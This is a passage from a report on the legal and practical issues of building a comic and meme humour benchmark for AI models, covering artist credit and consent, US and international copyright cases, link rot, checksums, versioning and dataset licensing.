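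People who download the benchmark need a legal basis in their own countries too. A Singaporean team may be allowed to send its comics to a British company to verify the team's results, but the company can't use the UK's mining exception to copy them for a commercial test.

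## What credit, permission and removal rights should artists have?

A team that may lawfully copy a comic still has to decide how to treat the artist, who may want credit, a say in whether the team uses the comic at all, and some control over it after release. These are separate matters, though dataset papers often treat one as settling the others. Naming Anton Gudim beside a comic doesn't give anyone permission to copy it. Even a valid licence shows only that the artist allowed a use, possibly one they never imagined.

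### Finding the author

Credit is the easiest of the three to give, provided the team knows whose work it has. A comic saved from a meme page often carries no name, or the name of whoever reposted it. A search for the author can go like this:

1. Run a reverse image search on the whole picture and then on each panel, because the copy may be a crop of something longer.
2. Compare the copies and look for a signature on the one with the widest margins. A watermark in the corner may belong to an account that reposted the comic.
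3. Look for the earliest post. Its date is only a clue, since the artist may have deleted the original or first published it somewhere the search engine doesn't cover.
4. See whether the account behind that post publishes other work in the same style. If doubt remains, ask its owner.

If the artist can't be identified, it is better to record "unknown" than to guess. A meme needs separate credits for the person who made the picture and the person who wrote the caption, and the caption writer is often impossible to find.

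For each image, the team should record the author's name and account, the title, the source page, the dates of posting and download, the licence (or the lack of one) and every edit the team made. Some older datasets lack part of this information. Harvey (2022), in *Creative Commons and the Face Recognition Problem*, examined datasets built from photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, nearly all of which had licences that required credit.

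| Dataset | Information supplied with each image | How a user could credit the photographer |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, training images | Licence, date, address of the image file on Flickr | Look up the photo's number through Flickr's API, if the photo is still online |
| COCO, 2017 test images | Licence, date, address of COCO's own copy | No way to do so from the data file |
| FairFace | Age, gender and race labels | No way to do so from the data file |
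| FFHQ | Photographer, title, source page, licence, dates | Search a 267 MB data file |
| Flickr Diverse Faces | Photographer, title, source page, licence, dates | Read the data file |

COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, is the most widely used benchmark for detecting objects in pictures. Its 2017 test images came with less information than its training images. FFHQ did record the photographers' names, but the file crashed Harvey's text editor, so in practice few people would see them.

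A team with 1,000 comics can list each artist, with a link, on a web page instead of putting the credits inside the images given to the model. Harvey's *IBM Diversity in Faces* (2021) notes that Creative Commons guidance accepts a link to a page of credits in some cases.

### Moral rights and cropped comics

In many countries, artists have moral rights, which they keep even after selling the copyright. Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, describes two. The right of attribution lets artists claim a work as theirs, and the right of integrity lets them object to changes or other derogatory treatment that would harm their honour or reputation. National law decides what artists can do about a breach, so protection varies by country.

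The US grants attribution and integrity rights for very few works. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Copyright Attribution and Integrity*, they apply to paintings, drawings, prints and exhibition photographs that exist as single copies or in signed, numbered editions of up to 200. Electronic publications don't qualify, so a comic posted on X almost certainly lacks these protections in the US.

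Elsewhere, cropping off a signature raises an attribution problem, which the team can largely solve by naming the artist beside the comic. Cropping out the words "yes" and "but", as Hu and colleagues did, is more of an integrity problem. Gudim could argue that the two words set up the joke and that removing them makes him look like a weaker cartoonist. The team could answer that his reputation doesn't suffer, because it shows the cropped version only to models and annotators and links readers to the original. This is the better argument as long as the cropped files stay private. Nandy and colleagues would find it harder to make because they published stick-figure versions of his comics.

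An offensiveness label may also bother an artist more than cropping does. If a benchmark credits someone by name and marks their comic as hateful, they might call that derogatory treatment. A court could instead see the label as ordinary criticism, but the team should at least be able to defend it.

### US law on removing an artist's name

American artists have a different remedy in Section 1202 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, which protects copyright management information, including a work's title, its author's name and its terms of use. It forbids people to remove this information intentionally without permission, or to distribute copies knowing that someone has removed it. Either act is a violation only if the person knows, or has good reason to know, that it will help or hide an infringement.

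Many claims fail on the second condition. The Authors Guild (2017) quotes the legal scholar Jane Ginsburg, who points out that even deliberately deleting an author's name is lawful if the copyright owner can't prove that condition. In *Authors, Attribution, and Integrity*, the U.S. Copyright Office suggested that Congress consider giving authors more recourse under this section.

Courts have also read "intentionally" narrowly. Don Logan, a landscape photographer, sued Meta because Facebook's automatic thumbnails cut off his signature. Loeb & Loeb's *Logan v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023) reports that the court dismissed the claim because Facebook crops every photo to the same size and the signature happened to fall outside the frame. The court added that the result might differ if Facebook had removed only the signature.

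A team that crops only signatures would be close to that second situation. It would have removed them intentionally, and the artist would then have to prove the link to infringement. If the team tests models privately and keeps the artists' names in its records, the crop hides nothing. If it publishes the unsigned files, it could foresee that people would repost them without credit.

The panel labels are harder to classify. Gudim could argue that they are the series' title and that Hu and colleagues cropped them out deliberately. Hu and colleagues could reply that the words are part of the joke and were removed to make the test harder. Even if Gudim won on this point, he would still need to show that the researchers had reason to expect the crop to help or hide an infringement, and they say he gave them permission to use the comics.

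Damages can range from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, and the statute doesn't require the work to be registered. For 1,000 comics published with the signatures cropped off, the minimum could be $2.5 million. A non-profit educational institution pays nothing if it proves that it didn't know, and had no reason to believe, that it was breaking the law.

### Beaulier v. Meta

In March 2026, the 3D artist Austin Beaulier sued Meta under the same section. Beaulier had published models on Sketchfab, a site for sharing 3D work, and had added its "NoAI" tag to them. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2026), the tag, which artists must switch on themselves, puts a machine-readable notice on the model's web page. The complaint alleges that Meta found his work through Objaverse-XL, an academic dataset of more than ten million 3D models, and lost the credits and licence terms when it converted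 the files for training.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in August 2026 but gave Beaulier 21 days to amend it, according to MLex's *Meta wins dismissal of AI training copyright suit, but amendment permitted* (2026). According to Loeb & Loeb's *Beaulier v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the court agreed that the NoAI tag and the licence details counted as copyright management information, and that he had adequately alleged their removal. But it found that he hadn't plausibly alleged that Meta removed them intentionally, since Meta converted every file in the same way to make it usable. He also hadn't shown distribution, because he alleged only that Meta used the files internally.

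Both reasons would help a university that resizes all its comics and tests models in private, but they would help less if it then published the resized files. A public download looks much more like distribution than Meta's internal use did, and the distribution rule requires only the link to infringement and that the team knew the information was gone. Keeping the credits in a separate file and publishing it with the images is an easy precaution.

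A company's motive for removing copyright notices can matter too. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors claimed that Meta had stripped these notices from their books. Dickstein and Kahn (2025), in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, report that the judge first let this claim proceed because Meta might have removed the notices to hide what it had trained on. The claim failed in June 2025 because the copying itself was fair use, so there was no infringement to conceal (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*). A benchmark team with a strong fair use case therefore has a good defence against such a claim.

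### What to ask an artist

A request for permission has to describe the use well enough for the artist to make a real choice. "May we use your comics for research?" leaves out almost everything they might object to. A better message explains:

- which comics the team wants, and whether it will crop, translate or redraw them;
- whether it will only test models on them or may also train models, and which companies will receive copies;
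- whether it will publish the files or just links, and whether commercial users may download them;
- what the annotations will say, especially if one might call a comic offensive;
- what name the credit will use;
- how long the artist can withdraw, and what the team can't do about copies that others already have.

Artists should be able to agree to some uses of their work and refuse others. Many will probably accept a private test but not a public folder of full-size comics. Artists who don't reply haven't consented, so the paper should report how many artists the team contacted, how many agreed, how many refused and what the team did about those who didn't reply. YesBut names two artists after an "e.g." when describing its permissions, and these figures would have let readers check them.

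An account's owner can consent to the use of comics they drew and still hold the rights to, but not necessarily to the use of everything else they post. An employer may own the copyright, or the artist may have sold it to a publisher. Artists also share guest strips and friends' work, and the owner of a meme page may hold rights to a few captions and none of the pictures. The request should therefore ask the owner to confirm authorship of each linked comic, and the team should check each one for someone else's signature.

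### When a licence didn't match expectations

Many photographers on Flickr chose Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on conditions such as giving credit or not making money from it. In 2014, researchers at Yahoo and elsewhere published a list of about 100 million such photos and videos and described it as free and legal to use. Researchers then used the list to build face-recognition datasets.

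One of these, MegaFace, became a leading face-recognition benchmark. Harvey (2021), in *MegaFace*, checked the licences of all 3,311,471 photos in the dataset and found that 69% prohibited commercial use. All the licences required credit, but the dataset gave none. Its creators had presented it partly as a way for buyers to identify the best algorithm, and companies advertised their results. So even a benchmark can have commercial uses that a photographer who chose a non-commercial licence might not have wanted.

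Harvey counts each uncredited photo as a licence violation, which may overstate the number of violations. The conditions bind only people who need the licence, and some of these uses may have been fair use in the US, which needs no licence. Fair use would also apply to photos whose photographers had refused any licence, so it isn't evidence that photographers expected their work to be used this way.

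The public learned about Diversity in Faces, an IBM dataset with links to about a million Flickr photos, when NBC News reported on it in March 2019. IBM said the project was for research and would make face recognition fairer, according to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019). But Fortune's *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (2019) reports that IBM hadn't asked the photographers or the people in the pictures for express consent.

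Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, found about a dozen of her photos in the dataset, including one of a friend's family eating ice cream. She had licensed them for reuse, but she says in CBS News' *If Your Image Is Online, It Might Be Training Facial-Recognition AI* that she would have felt differently "if anybody had asked at all".

The Center for Data Innovation's *Copyright Law Should Not Restrict AI Systems From Using Public Data* (2019) argues that the licences made IBM's use lawful and that people's discomfort doesn't change this. That is a fair reply to a claim of copyright infringement, but West objected to not being asked. Creative Commons' *Use and Fair Use* makes the same distinction: its licences remove copyright restrictions but are a poor tool for protecting privacy or settling research ethics.

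A photographer's licence also doesn't provide consent from the people in the picture. In Biometric Update's *MegaFace facial recognition dataset origin raises privacy and liability concerns*, the law professor Faye Jones argues that scanning the faces for an algorithm contest without telling people breaks Illinois law, even if sharing the photos was legal. Few comics raise this problem, but many memes show real people. A team takes a bigger risk if it asks a model to identify those people than if it asks the model to explain the joke.

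### What creators say they want

Surveys suggest that most creators want to be told when their work is used for AI and asked for their consent, though almost all the questions are about training. The latest figures come from a 2026 survey by the Association of Photographers, a British professional body. Of the members who responded, 85.3% wanted companies to train AI on images only if the photographer had opted in, and all wanted companies to be open about what they use, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*. Members who are angry about AI may have been more likely to respond.

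Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports on a British survey of 13,574 writers. They weren't necessarily opposed to AI training, but 91% would require their permission, 96% fair payment and 87% credit. Most didn't know whether anyone had trained a model on their work.

Adobe's *How Creatives Are Thinking About AI* (2026) reports an even higher figure, with 97% opposing training without consent, but only among the most sceptical tenth of respondents. Adobe sells AI tools, so it has an interest in how these results look.

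An older survey suggests that money isn't every artist's main concern. *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 459 artists, and about half needed no payment for the use of their work in training. Over 80% wanted developers to disclose in detail which artworks they had used, according to AIhub's *Understanding artists' perspectives on generative AI art and transparency, ownership, and fairness* (2025). AIhub adds that the artists "strongly opposed" for-profit companies benefiting, but only 22.8% chose that answer, so the wording seems too strong.

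Social-media users have similar reservations about research. Fiesler and Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users for a 2018 paper and found that few had known that researchers could use their public tweets. Most thought researchers shouldn't do so without consent, though their answers depended on who was doing the research and what it was about.

Artists may object less to having their work used in a benchmark than in training, because a benchmark doesn't teach a model to imitate them, but this is a guess until someone asks them. The existing surveys support disclosing sources and asking permission more than they support assuming that artists will refuse.

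### Removal requests and opt-outs

IBM accepted removal requests by email but offered no way to search its Diversity in Faces dataset, so West discovered her photos only through a tool NBC had built. She then had to let IBM use her Flickr ID to find the photos.

Nvidia, the chip maker behind FFHQ, did better by publishing a search tool and instructions for removal. Yet by 2022, according to Harvey, it hadn't removed any photos, and it didn't answer when he asked whether anyone had requested a removal. About 5,000 of the 70,000 photos had disappeared from Flickr by then. Some of the photographers may have closed their accounts, but others probably wanted the pictures gone and didn't know that Nvidia had copies.

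A benchmark team can make removal easier by publishing a searchable list of artists and setting a deadline for answering requests. It should let artists withdraw all their work at once instead of one image at a time. It must also explain the limits of removal. The team can delete its own copies, leave the work out of the next version and notify the people it knows have downloaded the files, but it can't recall other copies. Each removal also changes the set of images used to test later models.

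Photographers protested against Diversity in Faces in 2019, and one of them led a class action that sought $1,000 to $5,000 for each violation of Illinois's biometric privacy law. Harvey listed the dataset as inactive by 2022, but he doesn't establish which of these pressures led to its withdrawal. Hosts can act much faster. When Harvey told Hugging Face that it was distributing FairFace, the company removed access within hours. But he found that withdrawn datasets tended to return as file-sharing downloads or new copies on the code-sharing site GitHub.

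If artists can opt out before their images are collected, they don't have to track down copies later. A team can check a register of works or accounts whose owners have opted out, or look for a tag such as Flickr's "no_cv", which Nvidia suggested for people who don't want their photos in computer-vision research.

An opt-out may also be unclear about whether it covers testing. Sketchfab's NoAI terms are unusually broad because they forbid using tagged work as an input to generative AI systems. Asking a vision-language model to explain a tagged work would presumably violate those terms, even if nobody trained a model on it.

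### When the target of the joke asks

The main objection to generous removal rights is that people could use them to weaken a test. A politician or company mocked in a comic might prefer that nobody tested whether models understand the joke. If 40 of 1,000 comics mock one company, removing them shrinks the test by only 4% but eliminates everything it contained about that company. If the company is an AI developer whose model did badly on those comics, it would have a second motive to get them removed.

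Most of this risk goes away if only authors can have a comic removed without giving a reason, because the politician didn't draw the comic. Public figures and companies would need a legal reason, such as defamation. A private person whose face appears in a meme has a stronger case because they may never have sought attention, so the team should consider such requests on privacy grounds.

Under this rule, a company could buy the copyright in a comic that mocks it and then ask for removal as the owner. To guard against this, the team can give the removal right to the person who drew the comic and treat later owners like anyone else with a legal claim. An artist might also withdraw their comics because a paper criticised them as racist. The team may be able to refuse under American fair use law, because courts don't expect authors to license criticism of their own work. It could then keep the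 comics that its criticism depends on, restrict access to them and remove the others.

The team should also publish a count of removals for each version, broken down by whether the request came from an author, a person pictured or a target. If 30 comics about one company disappear between versions, readers can see which group asked, without the team naming any artist who wanted to leave quietly.

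## How can the benchmark be released so that results can be repeated, and under what licence?

To repeat a published score, another team needs the same images, reference answers and scoring rules. The benchmark's creators wrote the answers and rules, so they can publish them. They usually don't own the images, and the way they provide the images determines how much of their work others can check.

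### Four forms of release

| Form | What others can check | Who carries the legal risk | What fails over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image files | Everything | The team, the hosting site and people who copy the files | Removals change the set, and the host may close |
| Links and annotations | All the answers, but only the images still online | Mostly the people who download the images | Links break or lead to other pictures |
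| Files on request | Everything, if the team approves the request | The team and the people it sends copies to | The team stops replying |
| Hosted test that returns scores | Only the score | Mostly the team | The server closes, and nobody can run the test |

Releasing the files makes results easiest to check, because outsiders can look for duplicates, question a label or rerun the whole test years later. It is also the option most likely to infringe copyright, and it puts the comics where developers look for training data. A team can forbid training in its licence terms, but it would seldom find out if someone ignored them. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), which tracks how licence terms get lost as developers build on each other's work, developers declare the training data in the metadata of only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face.

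A link-only release passes the legal risk of downloading to each user. *Public Domain 12M* (2024), which describes a collection of public-domain images, points out that scraped datasets also leave the original websites to pay for the downloads. Serving a few thousand comics costs little, but the artist gains little from it, because scripted downloads don't bring visitors who might read the rest of the site or buy a book.

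Links also make it easier for a team to disclaim responsibility. Hong, Hutson and colleagues report in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) that someone found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal. One of the dataset's creators replied that this was up to the hosting website, because the creators were "not hosting any of these images". A link table also keeps information about pictures that have gone offline, so if an artist deletes a comic, the benchmark still contains an explanation of the joke.

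Sharing files on request gives approved researchers the full dataset, but only while somebody answers the requests. *Harm or Humor* depends on such an arrangement because all but 151 of its English images come from D-HUMOR, whose creators share it only with people who sign an access form. Sharshar and colleagues therefore publish only their own annotations for the D-HUMOR images. If D-HUMOR's creators stopped replying, new researchers could run the English image test only on the other 151 images.

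A hosted test offers the best protection against contamination, since a developer who never sees the images can't train on them. But the developer has to hand over the model so that the team's server can run it, which developers rarely want to do with a commercial model. If the server sends the images to the developer's model instead, the developer could keep them. The team could also publish the images and hide only the answers, but then it takes on all the legal risk of releasing them.

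Hiding the answers also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in them. If Nandy and colleagues had hidden the answers to their YesBut benchmark, nobody outside the team would have noticed the unfinished explanation. The server should also limit how often each developer can submit, because a developer who submits 50 slightly different models and reports the best score will benefit from luck.

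### How fast links break

Link rot is the gradual loss of images as the pages that host them change or disappear. Measured rates vary widely. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) compares 2018 and 2023 downloads of Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web images. In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random sample of CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image links that had all worked in March 2023. *Public Domain 12M* cites a Pew Research figure for ordinary web pages.

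| Links | Time between checks | Share lost | Equivalent yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, 3.3 million images | About 5 years | 12% | About 2.5% |
| CommonPool, sample of 12.8 million images | 25 months | 21.4% | About 11% |
| Web pages that existed in 2013 | About 10 years | 38% | About 5% |

The CommonPool figure includes some images that are still online. In 19.0% of the failed downloads, the website refused access, but some of those images opened normally in a browser, so the sites were probably blocking the download program. Even without these refusals, about 17% of the links failed in 25 months. Hong and colleagues say their own server or connection may also have caused some errors. With 1,000 comics, a person can open every failed link by hand before counting it as lost.

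Other checks of large collections give similar results. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that about 10% of LAION-5B's links were dead roughly a year after its release. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), 76.1% of the links tried from DataComp, the project behind CommonPool, downloaded successfully. Only 39.6% produced a usable image, but most of that further loss came from the researchers' rule excluding images less than 256 pixels on the shorter side.

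Links on the same website often fail together. Of the 2.7 million failed CommonPool downloads, 1.5 million came from sites that didn't deliver a single image in the sample. A benchmark that takes all its comics from a few sites may therefore lose almost nothing for years and then lose hundreds of comics at once.

### How fast posts disappear

Social-media posts disappear faster than images on ordinary websites, at least on Twitter, where researchers have measured the loss most carefully. Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues (2022), in *This Sample seems to be good enough!*, found that 6.1% of tweets were unavailable after one day and 10.8% after ten. For tweets at least a month old, this curve fits the share still available after *d* days:

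$$\text{share available} = 0.46 + 0.40\,e^{-0.0017d}.$$

By this curve, 84% of tweets remain after a month and 52% after three years. About 38% of the tweets that survive their first month disappear over the next three years, compared with about 17% of those that survive two years. This implies that a benchmark released only as links will lose fewer items if it uses older posts, but models are more likely to have seen older comics in training.

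The curve covers all kinds of tweets over about five years, and comics may not follow it. A cartoonist has a reason to keep an archive online, while an account that reposts other people's work may get suspended. Not every missing tweet was deleted. In the first days, about 44% of the missing tweets still existed, but their authors had restricted who could see them.

Missing posts can change a dataset's content as well as its size. In October 2021, Elmas (2023), in *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, tried to retrieve 3.48 million random tweets from 2020 and got 61% of them. For particular topics, the share ranged from 15% for the QAnon conspiracy theory to 70% for the iPhone, mainly because Twitter had suspended accounts. In collections on uncontroversial topics, tweets with negative or hateful language were more likely to be missing than other tweets. A humour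 benchmark released only as links could lose its harshest jokes in the same way.

Older evidence is more reassuring. In *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, Zubiaga (2017) retrieved what remained of 30 collections totalling more than 147 million tweets and found the text still largely representative. Elmas replies that some of those collections covered uncontroversial events such as the Super Bowl, and that others came from a time when Twitter may have moderated less. Both findings can also be true, because a collection's overall wording can stay much the same while a small group of posts, such as dark jokes, shrinks sharply.

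### What missing comics do to a score

Here is an illustrative example. The expanded YesBut benchmark has 1,262 comics. If 5% of the remaining links failed each year, about 1,082 would still work after three years:

$$1{,}262 \times 0.95^3 \approx 1{,}082.$$

A model that got 946 comics right on the full set scored 75%. Its score on the remaining comics depends on which 180 are missing, and could range from 71% (766 correct), if it had got all 180 right, to 87% (946 correct), if it had got them all wrong.

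Neither extreme is likely. If the comics went missing at random, the score would stay within about one percentage point of 75% in 95% of cases. But if platforms mostly removed jokes that were hard for the model, and it had got only half of the 180 right, it would score 79% on the remaining comics. A newer model that scored 78% on those comics would then look three points better than the published 75%, although it is slightly worse than the old model.

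### Working links that lead to the wrong picture

Counting dead links underestimates how much of a dataset has been lost or changed, because a working link can return a different file. Of the 2.9 million Conceptual Captions images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million exactly matched the 2018 files. The other 1.8 million had changed, though many of the changes may be harmless, since websites often recompress and resize images.

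A link can still work but no longer return the original image. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* describes an expired web domain whose new owner returned an advertisement for every image request. *Theia* (2026), which describes rebuilding the image dataset Incidents1M from its links, warns of error pages disguised as images. If a script checks only whether a download succeeded, it could show a model an advertisement and then mark its answer against the explanation of a missing comic.

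The usual safeguard is a checksum, a cryptographic hash that the team computes from each file when it collects the images and that users compare with their own downloads. But anyone who discarded every file that failed this test would have kept only a third of Conceptual Captions. Perceptual hashes tolerate recompression, but they may also miss a small change in wording that spoils a joke. It makes sense to use both:

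1. Accept any file whose checksum matches.
2. If only the perceptual hash matches, have a person compare the comic with its annotations.
3. Treat everything else as missing until someone has looked at it.

If the same proportion of images changed as in Conceptual Captions, about 670 of the 1,082 surviving YesBut comics would fail the checksum test. Looking at those 670 would take roughly two hours at ten seconds each.

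The team should build these checks into its own download script. FaceScrub and PubFig, two older face datasets, included checksums but no official script. Of the six most popular third-party scripts for each dataset, only one verified the checksums.

Differences in processing can also look like changes to the images. The same study compared embeddings of the 408 million pictures in LAION-400M at three dates. It counted 175 million changed images after five months but only 8 million more after another four months. Websites are unlikely to have changed so many pictures and then almost stopped. Much of the first figure therefore probably comes from differences in how the researchers and LAION processed the files. A benchmark team can avoid this by computing its hashes from the original downloads, before any resizing.

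### Keeping and replacing images

Hashes can show that an image is missing but can't restore it. Public web archives are only a limited help. Hong and colleagues looked up 1,000 of their failed links in the best-known archive, the Wayback Machine, and found records for only 21.3%. A team can improve on this by asking an archive to save each page on the day the team collects the comic. The archived copy may outlast the artist's own post, so the team should mention this when asking for permission.

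Where the law allows, the team can also keep private copies for settling disputes. These copies are no use if the team loses interest, so it may be better to keep them in a university library or archive than in one researcher's account.

Replacing missing images is a poor way to repair a benchmark. To get exactly 100,000 images, *Theia* automatically replaced any image whose link failed with another from the 1.7 million it hadn't used. *Public Domain 12M* describes replacing withdrawn pictures with similar ones, chosen by embeddings, image size and other features. Both methods are reasonable for training data, where one photograph of a flood can often replace another. But a comic that looks similar may have a completely different joke, so the old explanation would be wrong. A team that adds comics has to annotate them and call the result a new version.

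Regular checks at least reveal broken or changed links early. *VisoGender* (2023), a link-based benchmark for gender bias, commits to testing its links every six months and inspecting a random sample of the images in case a link now leads to something else. It also provides a checking script and a form for reporting problems.

### Numbered versions and common subsets

Every change to the images or answers needs a new version number and a short note of what changed, and anyone publishing a score should name the version they used. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a dataset of dog-waste photographs, goes further by using identifiers computed from the dataset's contents. Changing even one bit changes the identifier, so users can detect unannounced edits.

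Some systems of this kind also let users pass copies to each other, which makes it practically impossible to recall an image. These systems suit photographs the team took itself better than comics an artist may later withdraw. A team with comics can instead publish a hash of the complete file list, which identifies the version of the benchmark without distributing the pictures.

Versions show that two scores come from different sets, but they don't make the scores comparable. To compare them, the team has to score both models on the comics that appear in both sets. Publishing every model's answer to every item, as far as the providers' terms allow, makes this easy. Someone with 1,082 surviving comics can then recalculate an old model's score on those comics without running it again, which may be impossible if the company has withdrawn it. In the YesBut example, this would show that the old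 model did better, with 79% against the new model's 78%.

A common subset shrinks with each comparison, because laboratories that download the comics in different years, or from networks blocked by different websites, will be missing different comics. The comics they all share may also be milder than the original set. The team should therefore report how many comics remain in each series, language and humour style, as well as the total.

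### What others can verify in PixelHumor

PixelHumor consists of links and annotations. Ryan and colleagues have promised to delete their own copies of the comics. Once they do, neither they nor anyone else can check whether a new download matches the image given to the models, unless they have saved hashes, which the paper doesn't mention. Saving hashes wouldn't break the promise, because nobody can reconstruct a comic from its hash.

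A publisher that reorganised its website could also break a seventh of the links in a day, since the paper's breakdown implies 400 comics from each of the seven series. If it were the publisher of *Cyanide and Happiness*, the broken links would include those to 42 of the 84 comics that the breakdown classes as dark.

Some results don't depend on the images. Once the team publishes the annotators' individual answers, anyone can recalculate how often they agreed. Readers could also resolve a contradiction in the paper. Ryan and colleagues give the share of non-humorous comics as 16%, one of the figures still marked as assumed, but elsewhere they count only 33 among the 2,800, or 1.2%.

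The panel-order test is much harder to repeat. The team put a random number in the corner of each panel and asked the models to list the numbers in reading order. The comics at the published links don't have these numbers. Another team could add its own random numbers, but then it couldn't tell whether a small difference from the published 61% came from the model or the numbering.

The annotators also seem to have used the random numbers to say which panel contributed most to the humour, so those answers may be unusable without the numbering. A small file listing each panel's position and number would solve both problems without reproducing any artwork.

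Other results depended on people's judgement. Evaluators rated the models' explanations of 350 comics from 1 to 7, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had the highest average, at 5.8. Two evaluators gave the same rating only 27% of the time, though their ratings were usually close. Publishing the explanations and individual ratings would let others check the averages, but new evaluators would probably produce somewhat different ones.

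### Who can license what

A benchmark involves at least two sets of rights. The artists or their publishers hold rights in the images, and the team holds rights in the explanations, labels and code it wrote. The team can license only what it wrote. If it marks a folder of other people's comics "free to use with credit", a company that relies on this still has no permission from the artists.

*MemeChain* (2026) describes a carefully released dataset on cryptocurrencies inspired by memes. The dataset is on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN that gives each dataset a permanent identifier. But its creators apply the CC BY 4.0 licence to everything in it, without separating their own work from the logos and web-page code they collected, which other people presumably own. The licence allows commercial reuse with credit, and it isn't clear that the creators had the right to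 grant this for the logos.

CommonPool also has a CC BY 4.0 licence, but Hong and colleagues point out that it covers only the table of links. The licence allows commercial use, even though the curators intended the collection for academic research and don't condone using it to train deployed models. A team that wants to limit how people use its annotations should put the limit in the licence.

Even the annotations may contain an artist's work. In one PixelHumor test, a model has to read out the words in each panel in order, so checking its answers requires a transcript. *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal* averages 60 words per comic, and one comic has 501. Publishing these transcripts would mean publishing the comics' dialogue, which the team can't license either.

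### The statement in Harm or Humor

Sharshar and colleagues release their annotations, labelling scheme and documentation under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, which requires credit, rules out commercial use and requires people who share adapted versions to use the same licence. They don't claim to own the jokes, pictures or videos, which stay under their original licences or the terms of the sites they came from. They promise to keep the credits and licence notices for material from Wikimedia Commons, and to remove items from future releases if an owner asks.

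But separating the layers doesn't give the team permission to distribute the second one. The dataset includes 180 videos from MemeDroid, a meme site. The team reports that the site's terms allow only personal, non-commercial use and prohibit distribution without permission. It includes the videos anyway "to ensure scientific reproducibility" and argues that using them for safety research is fair use.

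The argument is stronger for running the test than for sharing the videos, which people could also watch for fun. It also might not be a defence against a claim that the team broke MemeDroid's terms.

The team was more cautious with D-HUMOR, where it respected the access agreement and withheld the files. It could also have withheld the MemeDroid videos and published annotations and links instead, which would have affected only 15% of the 1,202 videos. For the 1,570 Arabic memes from Reddit, the team relies on Reddit's policy on public content, but the paper doesn't mention the written approval that Reddit requires for sharing data.

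The dataset's location is another weakness. Sharshar and colleagues link to a folder on an online drive, and the folder's owner can usually change or delete files without leaving a public record. A repository with permanent identifiers and numbered versions would be a better place for the annotations, which the team has the right to publish.

### Non-commercial terms and XKCD

XKCD is the only one of PixelHumor's seven series for which the paper names a licence. XKCD's author, Randall Munroe, releases the comics under Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial 2.5, which lets others use them non-commercially if they credit him.

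PixelHumor's creators could therefore probably have released the 400 XKCD comics as files, with credit and the same non-commercial terms. Later teams could then have compared models on a fixed set of comics even if every link failed. These comics make up only a seventh of the benchmark and reflect one artist's humour, so they couldn't replace the full test. But if a model's score on them stayed the same while its score on the linked comics rose, the team would have reason to suspect that the linked set had changed.

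A non-commercial licence fits a university that shares comics free of charge and publishes the results. It is less clear whether the licence covers a company that tests a model it sells. The company doesn't sell the comics, but it may use the score to improve or advertise its product, as companies did with MegaFace. Such a company can ask Munroe for permission or rely on a copyright exception.

The team must also decide whether to allow commercial use of its own annotations. If it forbids commercial use, cautious companies may not run the test, and the public will learn less about the models most people use. If it allows commercial use, a company can build the explanations into a product. Teams that mainly want many developers to report scores should probably allow commercial use, or state that the non-commercial condition doesn't prevent companies from testing their models.

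### How often licence labels are wrong

Users who rely on the label in a dataset catalogue will often get the terms wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) compares its own reading of dataset licences with the labels on three platforms:

| Platform | No licence specified | Label more permissive than the actual licence |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% |

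According to the audit, many of the permissive labels arose because people mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data. The same mistake may explain why Nandy and colleagues' comics have a software licence.

A correct licence label isn't always enough. Permissive licences let people reuse material if they pass on certain notices, which they can't do if a dataset's creators never supplied them. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 3.5% of the permissively labelled Hugging Face datasets it examined included the full licence text, and only 2.3% included both the text and a copyright notice. Of the software applications in the same audit, 91.9% included the licence text.

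Neither audit looked specifically at humour benchmarks, but a team releasing one can avoid both mistakes by including two files. One contains the full licence for the annotations and the name of their owner. The other lists each image's source, owner and terms, copied from the team's own records. The catalogue label should then describe only the annotations.

Before submitting a paper, the team should write these files and a description of how it collected and filtered the images. Conferences may have their own hosting and documentation requirements, so the team should read the current rules before promising artists that it will share only links. If reviewers need to see the comics themselves, the team can ask the artists for permission to show them.

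## What can replace scraped images?

Many of the problems with releasing a benchmark arise because the team doesn't own the pictures. Instead of scraping, the team can license pictures, have people make drawings or take photographs, use free collections, or generate new images. For each option, it needs to know whether the rights are clear, whether it can share the files, whether the pictures still test the intended skill, and what they cost.

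### Hateful Memes and Getty's photographs

In 2020, Facebook released Hateful Memes, a data set that tests whether a model recognises hate speech that depends on a picture and its caption together. For example, "Love the way you smell today" is a compliment over a picture of roses but an insult over one of a skunk. According to Meta AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge and data set*, the company rebuilt real memes with stock photographs from Getty Images to give researchers clear terms of use.

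For *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the US. Removing duplicates and images that weren't memes left 162,000. Annotators then discarded memes that weren't in English and those with nudity, calls to violence or other prohibited content. They also discarded memes with slurs, because a slur is hateful whatever the picture shows. About 46,000 candidates remained.

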